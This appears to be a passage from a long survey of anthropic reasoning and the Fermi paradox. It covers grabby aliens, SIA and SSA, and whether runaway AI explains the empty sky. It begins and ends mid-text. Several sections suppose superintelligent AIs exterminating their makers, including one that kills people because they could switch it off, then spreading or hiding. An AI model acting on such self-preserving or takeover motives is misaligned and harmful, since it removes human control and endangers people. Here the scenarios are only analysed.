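Another commenter replied that if intelligent life were common and expanded this fast, it would soon fill the universe, and few civilisations could arise under an empty sky after that. Nearly all the civilisations that ever saw an empty sky would therefore have arisen much earlier than ours. The first commenter found this worrying and asked whether we are late.

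In the static model, the expected number of fronts that have reached a given galaxy grows with the fourth power of the elapsed time, because more explosions have happened and each has spread through a larger volume. With five explosions expected in our past light cone and fronts moving at 99% of light speed, less than 1% of galaxies would still be untouched today, compared with 74% when half as much time had passed. A civilisation that sees no sign of an explosion should therefore expect to live in the earlier period.

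Olson uses this reasoning to set an upper limit on how often expanding civilisations appear. He assumes that the rate at which civilisations like ours arise follows the same pattern over time as the rate for expanding ones, and considers the case in which the untouched part of the universe is shrinking fastest today. In that case, about 63% of the universe is already occupied, and humanity is among the last 7–10% of civilisations to arise in conditions like ours. If expanding civilisations appeared much more often, it would be hard to believe that we arose as late as we did.

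For fronts moving near the speed of light, this limit corresponds to about one expected explosion in our past light cone. The limit from silence alone was about three, assuming we were certain to see every explosion. The date at which we arose therefore limits the rate roughly as tightly as silence would under that assumption, but the argument depends on when civilisations tend to arise and on treating ourselves as a typical one. It is also compatible with a universe that is more than half full.

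Under SSA, a quiet sky provides no evidence because every observer sees one, so little evidence would remain without the date. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, concludes that our existence in an untouched region would then give us almost no reason to think the universe is empty rather than 99.9% full.

### The grabby aliens model

Olson introduced his approach in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014). He later estimated the rate at which expanding civilisations appear from estimates of when Earth-like planets formed, adding several billion years for evolution. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Martin and colleagues replaced this with a simpler rule and tried to fit every parameter to something we can observe.

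The grabby aliens model describes civilisations that expand at a fixed speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them. No new grabby civilisation can begin inside an occupied region. The model has three parameters.

The first describes how steeply the chance of a new grabby civilisation rises with time. Hanson and colleagues assume that evolution must pass through n hard steps, each with an expected waiting time longer than its planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them by time t is proportional to tⁿ, so with six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. On a planet that succeeds, each step should on average take as long as the habitable time left over at the end. Earth has about 1.1 billion years left out of 5.4 billion, which suggests about 4 steps, but life appeared within about 0.4 billion years,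 which suggests about 12. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle value and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.

The second parameter sets the overall rate. They estimate it by treating today's date as a random draw from the dates on which grabby civilisations begin. This works even if humanity never becomes grabby. They compare it to judging that you could jump 1.3 metres high on a strange planet, which tells you something about its gravity even if you never jump.

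The estimate of how full the universe is now depends largely on the assumption that our date is typical of the dates when grabby civilisations begin. In the simulations, grabby civilisations on average already hold between a third and a half of the universe when a new one begins. Anyone who doubts that grabby civilisations exist has no reason to accept the assumption or the high occupied share that follows from it.

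Hanson and colleagues estimate the third parameter, expansion speed, from the absence of visible civilisations in our sky. Occupied regions would usually look much larger than the full Moon, so we should have noticed any that were visible. In a simulation with six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, at least three quarters of new civilisations could already see another one when they began. Speeds below about a third of light speed fit our observations very badly, and the team concludes that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

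To see what these values imply, they scatter up to 100 million possible starting points through a simulated block of space and time. They then delete each one that falls inside a region which an earlier civilisation has already reached. The survivors give the following estimates:

- Grabby civilisations now control 40–50% of the universe.
- Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. These are mostly small galaxies, and the Milky Way has as many stars as about a thousand of them.
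- If our descendants expand, they will meet another grabby civilisation in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

The speed estimate fails if expansion is hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes the assumption that expanding machines would be conspicuous. Hanson and colleagues accept that the changes aliens make might be subtle. In that case, the aliens could be expanding more slowly, and astronomers might find the faint circular edges of their territory.

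A simpler explanation for the empty sky is that nobody is there. Silence is more likely if aliens expand fast than if they expand slowly, but it is most likely if there are no aliens. Evidence that grabby civilisations exist therefore has to come from elsewhere, and Hanson and colleagues base theirs on when humanity appeared in the history of the universe.

### Is humanity early?

Civilisations like ours would be late if fast expanders had already filled most of the universe, but Hanson and colleagues argue that we would be remarkably early if nobody ever filled it. About 95% of stars outlive the Sun, and some last about two thousand times as long. If their planets stay habitable and advanced life requires several hard steps, more than 99% of it should appear after today. Fast-expanding, or "grabby", civilisations would explain why we appeared so early, because any civilisation that arises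 independently must do so before the universe is full.

The puzzle depends on habitable planets existing around red dwarfs, which are small, long-lived stars. Such planets orbit so close to their stars that one side may be in permanent daylight and they may be exposed to flares. Hanson and colleagues reply that life might take many different paths, and that ocean worlds would avoid most of these problems. But by their own figures, if no planet stays habitable for more than about 10 billion years, humanity could be as late as the tenth percentile even with six hard steps, which is only mildly surprising and hardly requires aliens to explain it.

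Tristan Cook rebuilt the model in 2022 and did not reproduce the conclusion that SSA implies grabby civilisations in our future. Hanson describes the dispute in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*. In a simple example, Cook assumed equal numbers of planets that last 5 billion and 100 billion years, and treated every number of hard steps as equally likely. With many hard steps, nearly all civilisations would arise late on the long-lived planets, so humanity's appearance after only 4.5 billion years strongly favours a single step.

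Hanson replied that this supports his point, because few hard steps and short-lived habitable planets were always the alternatives to a deadline. He also objected that Cook's main analysis started from a median of only about 10 billion years for the longest time a planet can stay habitable. Cook had also tried a median of 500 billion years, which the evidence pulled down to 7 billion. Hanson blamed this drop on the rarity of aliens in Cook's results. In 60% of them, a volume the size of the observable universe contained fewer than one grabby civilisation, which is too few to create a deadline. The date of our appearance therefore supports grabby aliens only for someone who already thinks they could be common and has independent reasons to believe in many hard steps and habitable red dwarfs.

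The astronomer Kipping rejected the model in a 2024 video, and Hanson replied in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*. Kipping thinks that planets around red dwarfs are probably uninhabitable, that nobody has established the hard-steps model, and that no experiment could refute the existence of aliens who move too fast to be seen. He prefers to suppose that expansion "just doesn't happen for some reason". Hanson responded that if intelligence is nearly inevitable on planets like Earth, the chance that it ever becomes visible must be absurdly small. Kipping's alternative is close to what sceptics about runaway AI want to show, but he gives no mechanism for it.

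The claim about speed is easier to test than Kipping suggests, because engineers can learn, without finding any aliens, how fast probes can go. The astrophysicist Avi Loeb has objected that speeds near that of light would require unrealistic amounts of energy and shielding. If he is right, expanding AIs would be visible long before they arrived, and the empty sky would regain most of its strength as evidence against them.

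Kipping's 2026 model drops the hard steps, which he says other researchers have since forcefully challenged. Its only inputs are a constant rate at which expansions start, their speed and the earliest date they can start. With expansion possible from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe would be full by now if one galaxy in a million had ever launched an expansion front at a tenth of the speed of light. For fronts near light speed, one galaxy in a billion would be enough.

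A partly filled universe therefore requires a starting rate within a narrow range. A much higher rate would leave almost no galaxies untouched, and a much lower one would leave the universe nearly empty. Olson estimates the chance that the rate is within a factor of ten of his upper limit at between about 0.1% and 10%, depending on how one models our uncertainty about it. These estimates don't take our existence into account, and SIA would change them. But they make an almost empty universe the more likely explanation for someone who starts out as uncertain about the origin of life as Sandberg and colleagues are.

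Barta (2023) argues in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox* that if the argument from earliness makes it surprising that we don't live around a red dwarf, it should also make it surprising that we don't belong to a grabby civilisation, since members of such civilisations would vastly outnumber everyone else. Hanson avoids this problem by comparing us only with civilisations that have not yet expanded. According to Aaronson, Hanson treats our being in this group as a brute fact. This choice of reference class is convenient, because including the members of grabby civilisations would make humanity look early again.

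One possible answer is that the expanders are not observers. Barta considers automated probes and beings that act intelligently without being conscious. He finds this unappealing for a civilisation spread across millions of galaxies, but it is less strange if the expanders are AIs that replaced their makers.

### If the expanders are AIs

If grabby civilisations are runaway AIs, intelligence explosions could be common in the universe as a whole even though we see none. Hanson and colleagues' estimates imply that a region the size of the observable universe would eventually contain between about 30,000 and 8 million such civilisations. Many would already exist, but their light would not have reached us.

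Neither the model nor the silence itself determines what fraction of civilisations produce an expansion. One expansion per million galaxies could mean that civilisations are equally rare and every one builds a runaway AI, or that they are a thousand times more common and only one in a thousand does.

Evidence of other civilisations would help to distinguish these possibilities. In the model's middle case, we should expect another civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 becomes grabby. We should expect one to be active there now only if the figure is below one in ten million, even if civilisations typically last a million years. Kipping and Loeb both took the first figure as a forecast of humanity's own chance of expanding, which Hanson says is a mistake. If no other civilisation has ever existed in the Milky Way, the chance that any given civilisation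 becomes grabby could be much higher than one in 10,000. Finding the remains of several civilisations that never expanded would be much better evidence against runaway AI than finding no sign of any.

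## Katja Grace's argument from the number of observers

While writing an honours thesis on the Great Filter in 2010, Katja Grace argued that our existence helps to distinguish a universe with very few civilisations from one where many arise but none spreads. She used the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), which favours hypotheses that imply more observers in our situation. In *SIA doomsday* (2010), she concludes that much of the filter probably lies ahead of us.

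If the filter is late, many civilisations reach our stage and then fail to spread, so there are more observers in our situation than if the filter is early and few get this far. SIA therefore favours worlds in which the steps behind us were easy, and by Hanson's reasoning those worlds have hard steps ahead.

Xu, in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, quotes an example Grace gave of how large the shift can be. Someone thinks there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that half of the filter lies ahead, and otherwise expects a future filter of at most one order of magnitude, which at least one civilisation in ten would get through. After applying SIA, this person should be fairly confident that the large future filter is real. Hanson's rough figure is one success per 10^22 stars. If half of those 22 orders of magnitude lie ahead, about 10^11 civilisations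 reach our stage. If only one order of magnitude lies ahead, about ten civilisations do. Applying SIA therefore multiplies the odds of the large future filter by 10^10, from one in a billion to ten to one in favour.

Hanson accepted the argument. In *Very Bad News* he wrote that he had drastically raised his estimate of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) and was now far more eager to improve refuges.

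Grace then applied the argument to AI in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. If humanity caused an intelligence explosion that reshaped the reachable universe, our star would have passed the entire filter. We would also have to be the first civilisation in roughly our past light cone to cause one, because any earlier explosion of this kind would already have reshaped our region. SIA counts heavily against our being the only civilisation in our situation when there might have been many. According to Grace, the size of the filter already makes such an explosion less likely, and SIA makes it much less likely.

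Lewis later made a version of this argument without SIA, and in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* he referred readers to Grace for a more thorough version. Grace's reasoning counts against any expansion from Earth, including peaceful colonisation by people.

### An example with three hypotheses

Suppose a region of space contains 1,000 planets on which intelligence could arise, and three hypotheses about it start out equally probable. If intelligence is rare, one civilisation arises and sees an empty sky. If intelligence is common but always dies out quietly, 1,000 civilisations see an empty sky. If intelligence is common and its AIs spread, ten civilisations see an empty sky before the AIs occupy the other 990 planets.

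SIA multiplies each prior probability by the number of civilisations in our position. The priors are equal, so the new probabilities are in the ratio 1 to 1,000 to 10. The probability of rare intelligence falls to about 0.1%, that of quiet extinction rises to 98.9%, and that of spreading AI falls to 1%.

This result counts heavily against the AI hypothesis, but only relative to quiet extinction. Its odds relative to rare intelligence have risen tenfold, because ten times as many civilisations would see an empty sky if it were true. Anyone who had ruled out quiet extinction from the start would now give spreading AI a probability of 91%.

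The outcome therefore depends on the prior probability of quiet extinction. If that prior is 0.1% and the other two hypotheses share the rest equally, SIA raises the probability of spreading AI from about 50% to 77%. In this example, SIA lowers that probability only if the prior for quiet extinction is above about 0.45%. In a footnote on Grace's argument, Shulman and Bostrom likewise write that the strength of her update depends on how much credence we give to other explanations of the filter.

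If intelligence is so rare that we are alone, our AI might undergo an intelligence explosion and spread, or it might not. Exactly one civilisation is in our position today in either case, so SIA does not favour one future over the other. Grace compares being first and about to have an explosion with being one of many civilisations that never will. Her argument doesn't establish how likely an explosion is if we are first.

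### The reference class decides the answer under SSA

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), the probability of a hypothesis depends on the share of the reference class that would be in our position if it were true. If the class contains only civilisations at our stage, all of them see an empty sky under each hypothesis, so the probabilities do not change.

Suppose the class also includes AIs, and the AIs on each of the 990 occupied planets count as one member. If AI spreads, only ten of the 1,000 members are in our position. Under the other two hypotheses, which are assumed to involve no AIs, all of them are. The probability of the AI hypothesis therefore falls to 0.5%, and it would fall further if the AIs on each planet counted as more than one member.

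| Rule | Intelligence is rare | Common, but dies out quietly | Common, and AI spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| SIA | 0.1% | 98.9% | 1.0% |
| SSA, civilisations at our stage only | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| SSA, with AIs in the class | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.5% |

Grace wrote that under SSA we should strongly expect no AI explosion if the reference class includes AIs, and strongly expect one if it doesn't. The second claim relies on the Doomsday Argument, which is about how many people will ever live. Each of us is roughly the 60 billionth human born. If there will only ever be 200 billion humans, a random human has a 30% chance of being among the first 60 billion. If there will be 200 trillion, the chance is 0.03%. Under SSA, our birth rank therefore favours the smaller total by a factor of a thousand.

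If AIs soon replace people and do not belong to the reference class, human history is short, and the self-sampling assumption (SSA) favours this future over a long human one. But if nuclear war or a plague ended human history equally early, SSA would favour that future by the same factor. The Doomsday Argument can therefore raise the probability of an AI takeover relative to long human survival, but not relative to other equally early ends.

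SIA cancels the ordinary Doomsday Argument, because a history with a thousand times as many people gains a factor of a thousand for its size. *SIA and the Two Dimensional Doomsday Argument* explains why SIA does not also cancel the version based on the filter. In the ordinary argument, the two possible human histories contain the same number of people in our position, meaning people born around now. An early and a late filter imply different numbers of civilisations in our position, so SIA favours whichever implies more.

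Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), compares SIA, SSA and a third principle, full non-indexical conditioning. At most one can be correct, but Grace finds that all three make human extinction more likely than we would otherwise think, although SSA gives different results for some parameters. Her summary of the thesis, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, explains this exception. SSA makes a large filter step more likely only between two stages that both have members in the reference class. If the class extends from us to similar people in the future, SSA favours a large step between us and them but has little bearing on what happens later. The three principles give much more similar results for extinction than for AI.

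### The argument with cosmological numbers

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, replace separate hypotheses with a continuous model. Civilisations at our stage arise at random in unoccupied space at rate γ. Each has a probability q of expanding across the universe, and every expansion front moves at speed v, measured as a fraction of the speed of light. The model does not distinguish between expansion by people and by the AI that replaced them, so a runaway AI that spreads counts towards q.

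The share of space that is still unoccupied today is e^(−γqv³s), where s is a constant that depends on the history of the universe and on when suitable planets formed. The number of civilisations that arise now under an empty sky is proportional to the rate multiplied by this share:

γ × e^(−γqv³s).

A higher γ produces more civilisations like ours until expansion fills the space in which they could arise. Nobody knows γ even roughly, so Olson and Ord treat every order of magnitude as equally plausible over an enormous range, such as from 10^−100 to 10^10 civilisations per cubic billion light years per billion years. This gives γ a prior density proportional to 1/γ. Weighting by the number of civilisations like ours and adding up over all values of γ gives

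∫ γ e^(−γqv³s) × (1/γ) dγ ≈ 1/(qv³s).

SIA therefore multiplies the prior for q by 1/q and the prior for v by 1/v³. Someone who starts out thinking that a civilisation like ours is equally likely to have a 50% or a 0.5% chance of expanding should end up 99% confident in the lower figure. If several independent obstacles stand between our stage and expansion, the same correction applies to the chance of getting past each one. Olson and Ord conclude that SIA raises every existential risk that all civilisations at our stage must face.

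The speed correction is even larger. Olson and Ord imagine someone who considers top speeds of 10% and 90% of the speed of light equally likely. SIA makes the lower speed 99.9% likely, because slow expansion leaves room for nearly a thousand times as many civilisations to arise today. A survey able to detect 30% of the expanding civilisations on our past light cone would reduce that probability to 73% if it found none. A perfect survey that found none would cancel the correction.

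No survey changes the estimate of q, though, because the amount of occupied space and the number of visible civilisations both depend on γ and q only through their product. Searching more galaxies therefore cannot remove Grace's pessimism about our future.

The size of the shift depends on the prior for q. Someone who considers every value between 10% and 100% equally likely starts with an average q of 55% and ends with 39%. Someone who considers every order of magnitude between one in a million and one equally likely starts with an average of about 7% and ends with about one in 72,000. SIA can make a small q almost certain only for people who already gave very small values substantial weight. The formula also assumes extreme uncertainty about γ. If we knew that civilisations were so rare that almost all of space would be unoccupied even if every one of them expanded, our existence would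 not be evidence about q.

*SIA won't doom you*, a contemporary reply to Grace, objects that her model ignores dates, even though we know roughly how old the galaxy is and every argument about the filter depends on time. If civilisations everywhere were only now reaching our stage, there could be many of them and the sky could still be empty without any filter ahead. This would require something to have delayed them all by similar amounts, since a lead of a few million years is enough to cross a galaxy. Olson and Ord's calculation also answers much of the objection, because they count only civilisations that arise 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, and the constant that contains the date cancels out of the result.

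Another calculation uses SIA to predict that expanding civilisations are common. Sandberg and colleagues had concluded that we could easily be alone, but they did not treat our existence as evidence that life is common. Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, kept their wide uncertainty about the origin of life and added this evidence. To avoid favouring his own conclusion, he lowered their median for how often life begins to once per 10^100 planets.

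Finnveden assumes that probes travel at 80% of the speed of light and regain that speed every 300 million years. Civilisations from about 1.74 × 10^16 Earth-like planets could have reached us by now. If a fraction f of such planets produces an expanding civilisation, the chance that none has arrived is about e^(−1.74 × 10^16 × f). The absence of arrivals therefore practically rules out any f above 10^−15, but higher values are more probable under SIA. Combining the two gives a median f of 3.9 × 10^−17, or about 0.7 expected arrivals, which is roughly as high as f can be without making the absence of arrivals improbable.

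Finnveden then simulated the expansion of these civilisations through a sphere 40 billion light years in radius. On average, probes from Earth arrive first in 5% of the space they can reach, and other civilisations would eventually take 64% of that 5% if Earth sent no probes. The 64% figure ranges from 49% to 81% when he varies the speed of the probes and the times at which planets and civilisations form.

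These results seem to contradict Grace, but Finnveden set the late filter aside. He assumed that a civilisation's chance of expanding is at least 1 in 10,000, with every order of magnitude from there up to 1 equally likely. Carl Shulman commented that this was too pessimistic, since it gives an average chance of only about 10%. Finnveden agreed about the average but replied that his distribution was too optimistic in another respect, because it excluded the much lower values that matter after applying SIA.

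By his figures, if every civilisation spread, the silence would allow only about one civilisation per 2.6 × 10^16 planets. If none ever spread, there could easily be one per million planets, which is 26 billion times as many. Even if the hypothesis that none spread began with a probability of one in a million, SIA would make it about 26,000 times as likely as the AI hypothesis. Finding quiet extinction implausible is therefore not enough for someone who accepts SIA to reject Grace's conclusion. They would need to be extraordinarily confident that at least one of the roughly 17 billion civilisations within reach would have spread.

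### Simulated observers

SIA counts everyone whose situation is indistinguishable from ours, and some of them might be living in computer simulations. A civilisation that controlled many galaxies could use a small part of its resources to simulate people who believe they live on a young planet under an empty sky. If simulated people can be conscious, they could vastly outnumber the people on real young planets.

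Shulman and Bostrom argue that SIA would then make us extremely confident that we are simulated, even if we initially gave this a small probability. If we add a fourth hypothesis to the example, in which AIs spread and simulate a trillion civilisations like ours, and give it a prior of one in a million, its weight under SIA is a million. The other three hypotheses have a combined weight of about 337. The fourth hypothesis therefore has a probability of 99.97%, and the probability of quiet extinction falls from 98.9% to about 0.03%.

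In an essay based on interviews with Shulman, Xu concludes that SIA does not favour a late filter for real civilisations. It favours hypotheses on which civilisations expand enough to claim most of the resources that could run simulations. Beyond that, it hardly favours one failure rate over another. Tristan Cook, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, reported in a discussion of the model that SIA no longer implied doom once he included simulations like us.

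The objection also reverses Grace's conclusion about AI. Shulman and Bostrom point out that advanced AI would make very large simulated populations easier to produce, so SIA favours the feasibility of AI if simulations are possible. The empty sky would no longer be evidence against that feasibility, because it could be part of the simulation.

A defender of Grace can reply that her argument still works for anyone who assumes that we are not simulated, because simulated people then no longer count and a late filter again implies the most observers like us. This assumption is reasonable for someone who thinks that our choices matter much more if we are real. But SIA assigns it a tiny probability, so someone who follows SIA should not believe it. And if we are simulated, humanity may still never reach the stars, since simulating a whole colonised galaxy takes far more computation than simulating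 one planet, and whoever runs the simulation might switch it off first.

### Alternatives to SIA

Many people regard such confident conclusions as a reason to reject SIA. A standard example is the presumptuous philosopher, who hears of two equally plausible cosmological theories, one implying ten trillion intelligent species and the other ten. He uses SIA to conclude that the first is a trillion times more likely, and he would keep believing it despite almost any experimental evidence against it.

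Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, separates two versions of this case. If the theories disagree about the size of the universe, he thinks we can draw no clear conclusion. If they agree about its size but disagree about how densely observers occur in it, he thinks the philosopher is right. Grace's hypotheses are of the second kind, since they concern how many civilisations arise in the same space.

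Neal's own method, full non-indexical conditioning, uses neither SIA nor a reference class. You take all your memories as evidence and ask how probable each theory makes it that someone with exactly those memories exists. If each civilisation at our stage has a tiny chance p of containing such a person, the chance that at least one of n civilisations does is

1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ np.

In the three-hypothesis example, this gives p, 1,000p and 10p, the same ratio as SIA. Neal's method therefore supports Grace's conclusion without requiring us to imagine that we were drawn at random from possible observers. He says the resulting pessimism about our future is milder than that of the Doomsday Argument and attributes it to evidence about the sky.

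The approximation fails if n is so large that someone with your memories almost certainly exists under every hypothesis. All three probabilities are then close to 1, so your existence is not evidence for any hypothesis over the others. Neal limits his method to universes too small to contain such duplicates. Xu objects that the method undermines itself, because it assumes there are no duplicates but also implies that there are almost certainly many.

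SIA also causes a problem for Grace because it implies that infinitely many observers like us certainly exist, if that is possible. In an infinite universe, infinitely many civilisations would see an empty sky under all three hypotheses, so Grace's comparison of their numbers would have no definite answer. A reader of Shulman and Bostrom blamed careless use of infinity rather than SIA. Olson and Ord avoid the problem by comparing the number of observers per unit of volume. Finnveden works with a very large but finite region and hopes that philosophers will eventually justify extending the results. Both solutions are workable, but they add an assumption that is not part of SIA.

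Stuart Armstrong proposes asking what we should do instead of what we should believe. Under his anthropic decision theory, our existence does not make crowded universes more probable. But everyone who reasons exactly as we do will make the same choice, so we should choose as if we were deciding for all of them. Someone who wants the best total outcome will therefore care more about universes that contain many copies of us. Finnveden explains that such a person makes the same decisions as someone who accepts SIA and has the same values.

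This largely removes the practical importance of Grace's argument. In the example, if intelligence is rare, one civilisation might determine what happens on all 1,000 planets. If civilisations never spread, 1,000 of them affect one planet each. If AI spreads, ten civilisations affect 100 planets each. Multiplying the number of civilisations by the number of planets each affects always gives 1,000, so no hypothesis deserves extra weight in a decision. The same is true for someone who accepts SIA and is 98.9% sure of quiet extinction, because the stakes are a hundred times higher if AI spreads and a thousand times higher if we are alone.

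Finnveden concludes that estimates made before any reasoning about observers should mostly determine which scenarios we prepare for. He makes an exception for people who care only about those already alive. Such people place no value on distant planets, and the many civilisations in our position give them a reason to act as if we will probably never leave the solar system.

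## AI that destroys its makers or stays out of sight

Grace's argument favours a universe in which many civilisations reach our stage and none spreads, but it leaves open what stops them. Some astronomers think the cause is AI, which might die with its makers or outlive them unseen. They accept that civilisations regularly build extremely powerful AI, which sceptics about runaway AI deny, and try to explain why we see no trace of it.

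### AI that arrives before space settlement

*Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) argues that AI advances much faster than space travel. Superintelligence may be only decades away, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet could take centuries. A civilisation therefore faces the dangers of AI while it still lives on one planet, where a single disaster can wipe it out. Garrett expects the same pattern everywhere and estimates that a typical civilisation communicates by radio for only 100 to 200 years.

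This period is L in the Drake equation. Garrett multiplies the three astronomical factors to get about 0.1. For the three factors that cover life, intelligence and technology he uses another 0.1, which he calls highly optimistic, since biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. The equation then becomes

N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 × L.

If L, the length of time a civilisation emits detectable signals, is 100 to 200 years, the Milky Way contains one or two radio-using civilisations at any time. Most large radio telescopes cover only a tiny part of the sky at once, so they would probably miss the signals.

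The same figures are a problem for Garrett. A rate of 0.01 per year means one new technical civilisation every century. If that rate had held for the past five billion years, 50 million of them would have arisen in our galaxy. A short lifetime reduces how many exist at once, but not how many have ever built AI.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), Centauri Dreams' review of Garrett's paper, objects that his explanation must also account for the machines that replace their makers. Their activity should be visible, which is also why Hanson rejected hostile AI as a late filter. Garrett agrees that machines would be especially well suited to space and could spread through the galaxy. He takes the absence of civilisations that span many stars as a sign that something stops the machines too. But an early filter would explain that absence equally well.

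Garrett describes two ways in which AI could end a civilisation. Rival groups might put AI into weapons before it became superintelligent, and its rapid decisions could turn a conflict into a nuclear war that destroyed both the AI and its makers. This would explain the silence, but only by preventing an intelligence explosion. Alternatively, a superintelligent AI might see its makers as a nuisance and kill them, perhaps with an engineered virus. The AI would survive, and Garrett does not explain why it would then stay on its home planet.

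The war would also have to come before a civilisation developed self-replicating probes. According to *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), a filter that strikes later is irrelevant to the Fermi paradox. Nearly every civilisation would therefore have to destroy itself after its AI became dangerous but before its machines could sustain themselves in space.

### AI that advances beyond our instruments

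Garrett's later paper, *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025), suggests that advanced civilisations could be common and long-lived but detectable only briefly, because they soon replace any technology that we know how to look for. This differs from the idea that AIs expand too fast for us to see them coming, because here the technology changes too fast for us to detect it.

In Garrett's model, a civilisation's technological level grows exponentially at a rate α, and we can detect it only between a lower level K_min and an upper level K_max. The time it spends between them is

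τ = ln(K_max / K_min) / α.

Garrett assumes that a technology improves about a millionfold between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete. That takes about 20 doublings, so the window for detecting it lasts about 2,000 years if technology doubles every century, 100 years if it doubles every five years, and 20 years if AI brings the doubling time down to one year. The assumed amount of improvement matters much less than the doubling time, because a trillionfold improvement would only double the window. If the length of the window, τ, replaces L in the Drake equation, a 20-year window gives an average of 0.2 detectable civilisations in the galaxy.

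The model works well for radio. Between about 1930 and 1990, a few powerful transmitters dominated Earth's radio signature, and since then large numbers of weak digital devices have taken over. The model works much less well for the waste heat that the infrared surveys looked for. *SETI's blind spot* (Garrett, 2026) itself recommends searching for heat from giant structures, because energy conservation makes it detectable whatever technology produces it. The model can also explain why we have missed civilisations that stay at home, but not why all of them would stay there and no machines have come here.

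### One exception is enough

The general objection comes from the astronomer Michael Hart, who argued in 1975 that a lack of interest in travel might explain why one species stayed at home in one period, but can explain the silence only if it holds for every species throughout its history. Wright and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I*, call ignoring this the "monocultural fallacy". Sandberg and colleagues make the same point about self-destruction in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, arguing that even if 99% of civilisations annihilated themselves, this would do little to explain why we see nobody.

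If each of 1,000 AIs has an independent 99% chance of staying quiet, the chance that they all do is about 0.004%. On average, ten of them would expand, and one is enough to fill the galaxy. The table shows how the requirement changes with the number of civilisations that build AI.

| Civilisations that build AI | Chance that all stay quiet if each has a 99% chance | Highest chance of expanding per AI that still makes silence as likely as not |
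|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | about 1 in 70 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | about 1 in 1,400 |
| 50 million | practically zero | about 1 in 70 million |

Garrett's optimistic inputs imply the bottom row. Reducing them by a factor of a million, as some biologists might, gives the top row, where 99% reliability is enough. But civilisations would then be so rare that AI is no longer needed to explain the radio silence. Even if each one transmitted for a million years, the galaxy would contain an average of only 0.01 transmitting civilisations at a time. Explanations based on AI are therefore most useful if civilisations are numerous, but they must then hold for almost every civilisation.

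### Minds that have no need to expand

In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio think that biological intelligence is usually a brief phase. Chemistry and metabolism limit organic brains, while electronic minds could keep developing for billions of years, probably in deep space. Rees and Livio suggest that people expect aliens to be aggressive and expansionist because natural selection shaped humans. Machines design their successors instead of competing to reproduce, so they "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all" and might lead quiet, contemplative lives.

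Even if some machines need not expand, others might. Rees and Livio also conclude that we will be unable to fathom the motives of such minds, so it is hard to be confident that all of them prefer contemplation. An AI can also want to expand without inheriting a drive to do so, because more matter and energy would help it achieve almost any large goal, such as knowledge, happiness or its own safety.

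Craig Walton, who researches the origins of life, objects in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* that machines would not escape natural selection. Selection needs only variation, inheritance and non-random differences in survival, and self-copying machines would have all three. An AI that tried to keep its copies identical could not coordinate them quickly across light years, and the copies would have to adapt to local materials and energy sources. Copies that spread more would then become more common. Walton concludes that an AI determined to avoid evolution would have to stay entirely at home.

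This argument applies only after an AI has started making copies, so it cannot show that any AI will start. It does show that restraint would be hard to maintain afterwards. A reader replied to Walton that evolved creatures repeat whatever was useful in the past, which never included interstellar travel, and that space is so hostile that settling it might be the Great Filter, perhaps even for AI. Another commenter pointed out that machines cope with space far better than living things, and that some are already leaving the solar system.

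Walton also finds it contrived that an AI would be aggressive enough to exterminate the civilisation that made it and then lose all interest in expanding. An AI with a small, local goal might behave this way if it killed people only because they could switch it off. But other civilisations or AIs could threaten it too, so the same motive would give it a reason to watch or occupy nearby stars. Walton thinks a better explanation is either that AI destroys itself along with its makers or that humanity is the first species in the galaxy to get this far.

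### Expansion that is hard to see

Sergey Popov proposed in 2026 that civilisations will hand their most complex decisions to AI, which will reject galactic expansion if it serves only prestige or romance. Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher, replies in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that what is rational depends on one's goals, so an AI with no interest in an empire could still want backups.

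Ivliev's explanation depends on a threshold, which a civilisation crosses when AI can maintain and extend its industry beyond its home planet with little help from living beings. The AI would have to plan for the long term, use local materials and make critical parts in space. It would also need robots that can build and repair, computers that last for centuries, and probes that can reach nearby stars. Ivliev roughly estimates that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from this threshold.

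Expansion takes few resources once the threshold is passed. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light carries 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, about as much as the sunlight that falls on one square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. Launching one probe a year for 10,000 years would send one to each of about 10,000 star systems within 100 light years. If each successful probe built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years.

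Ivliev expresses the decision as

pV > c,

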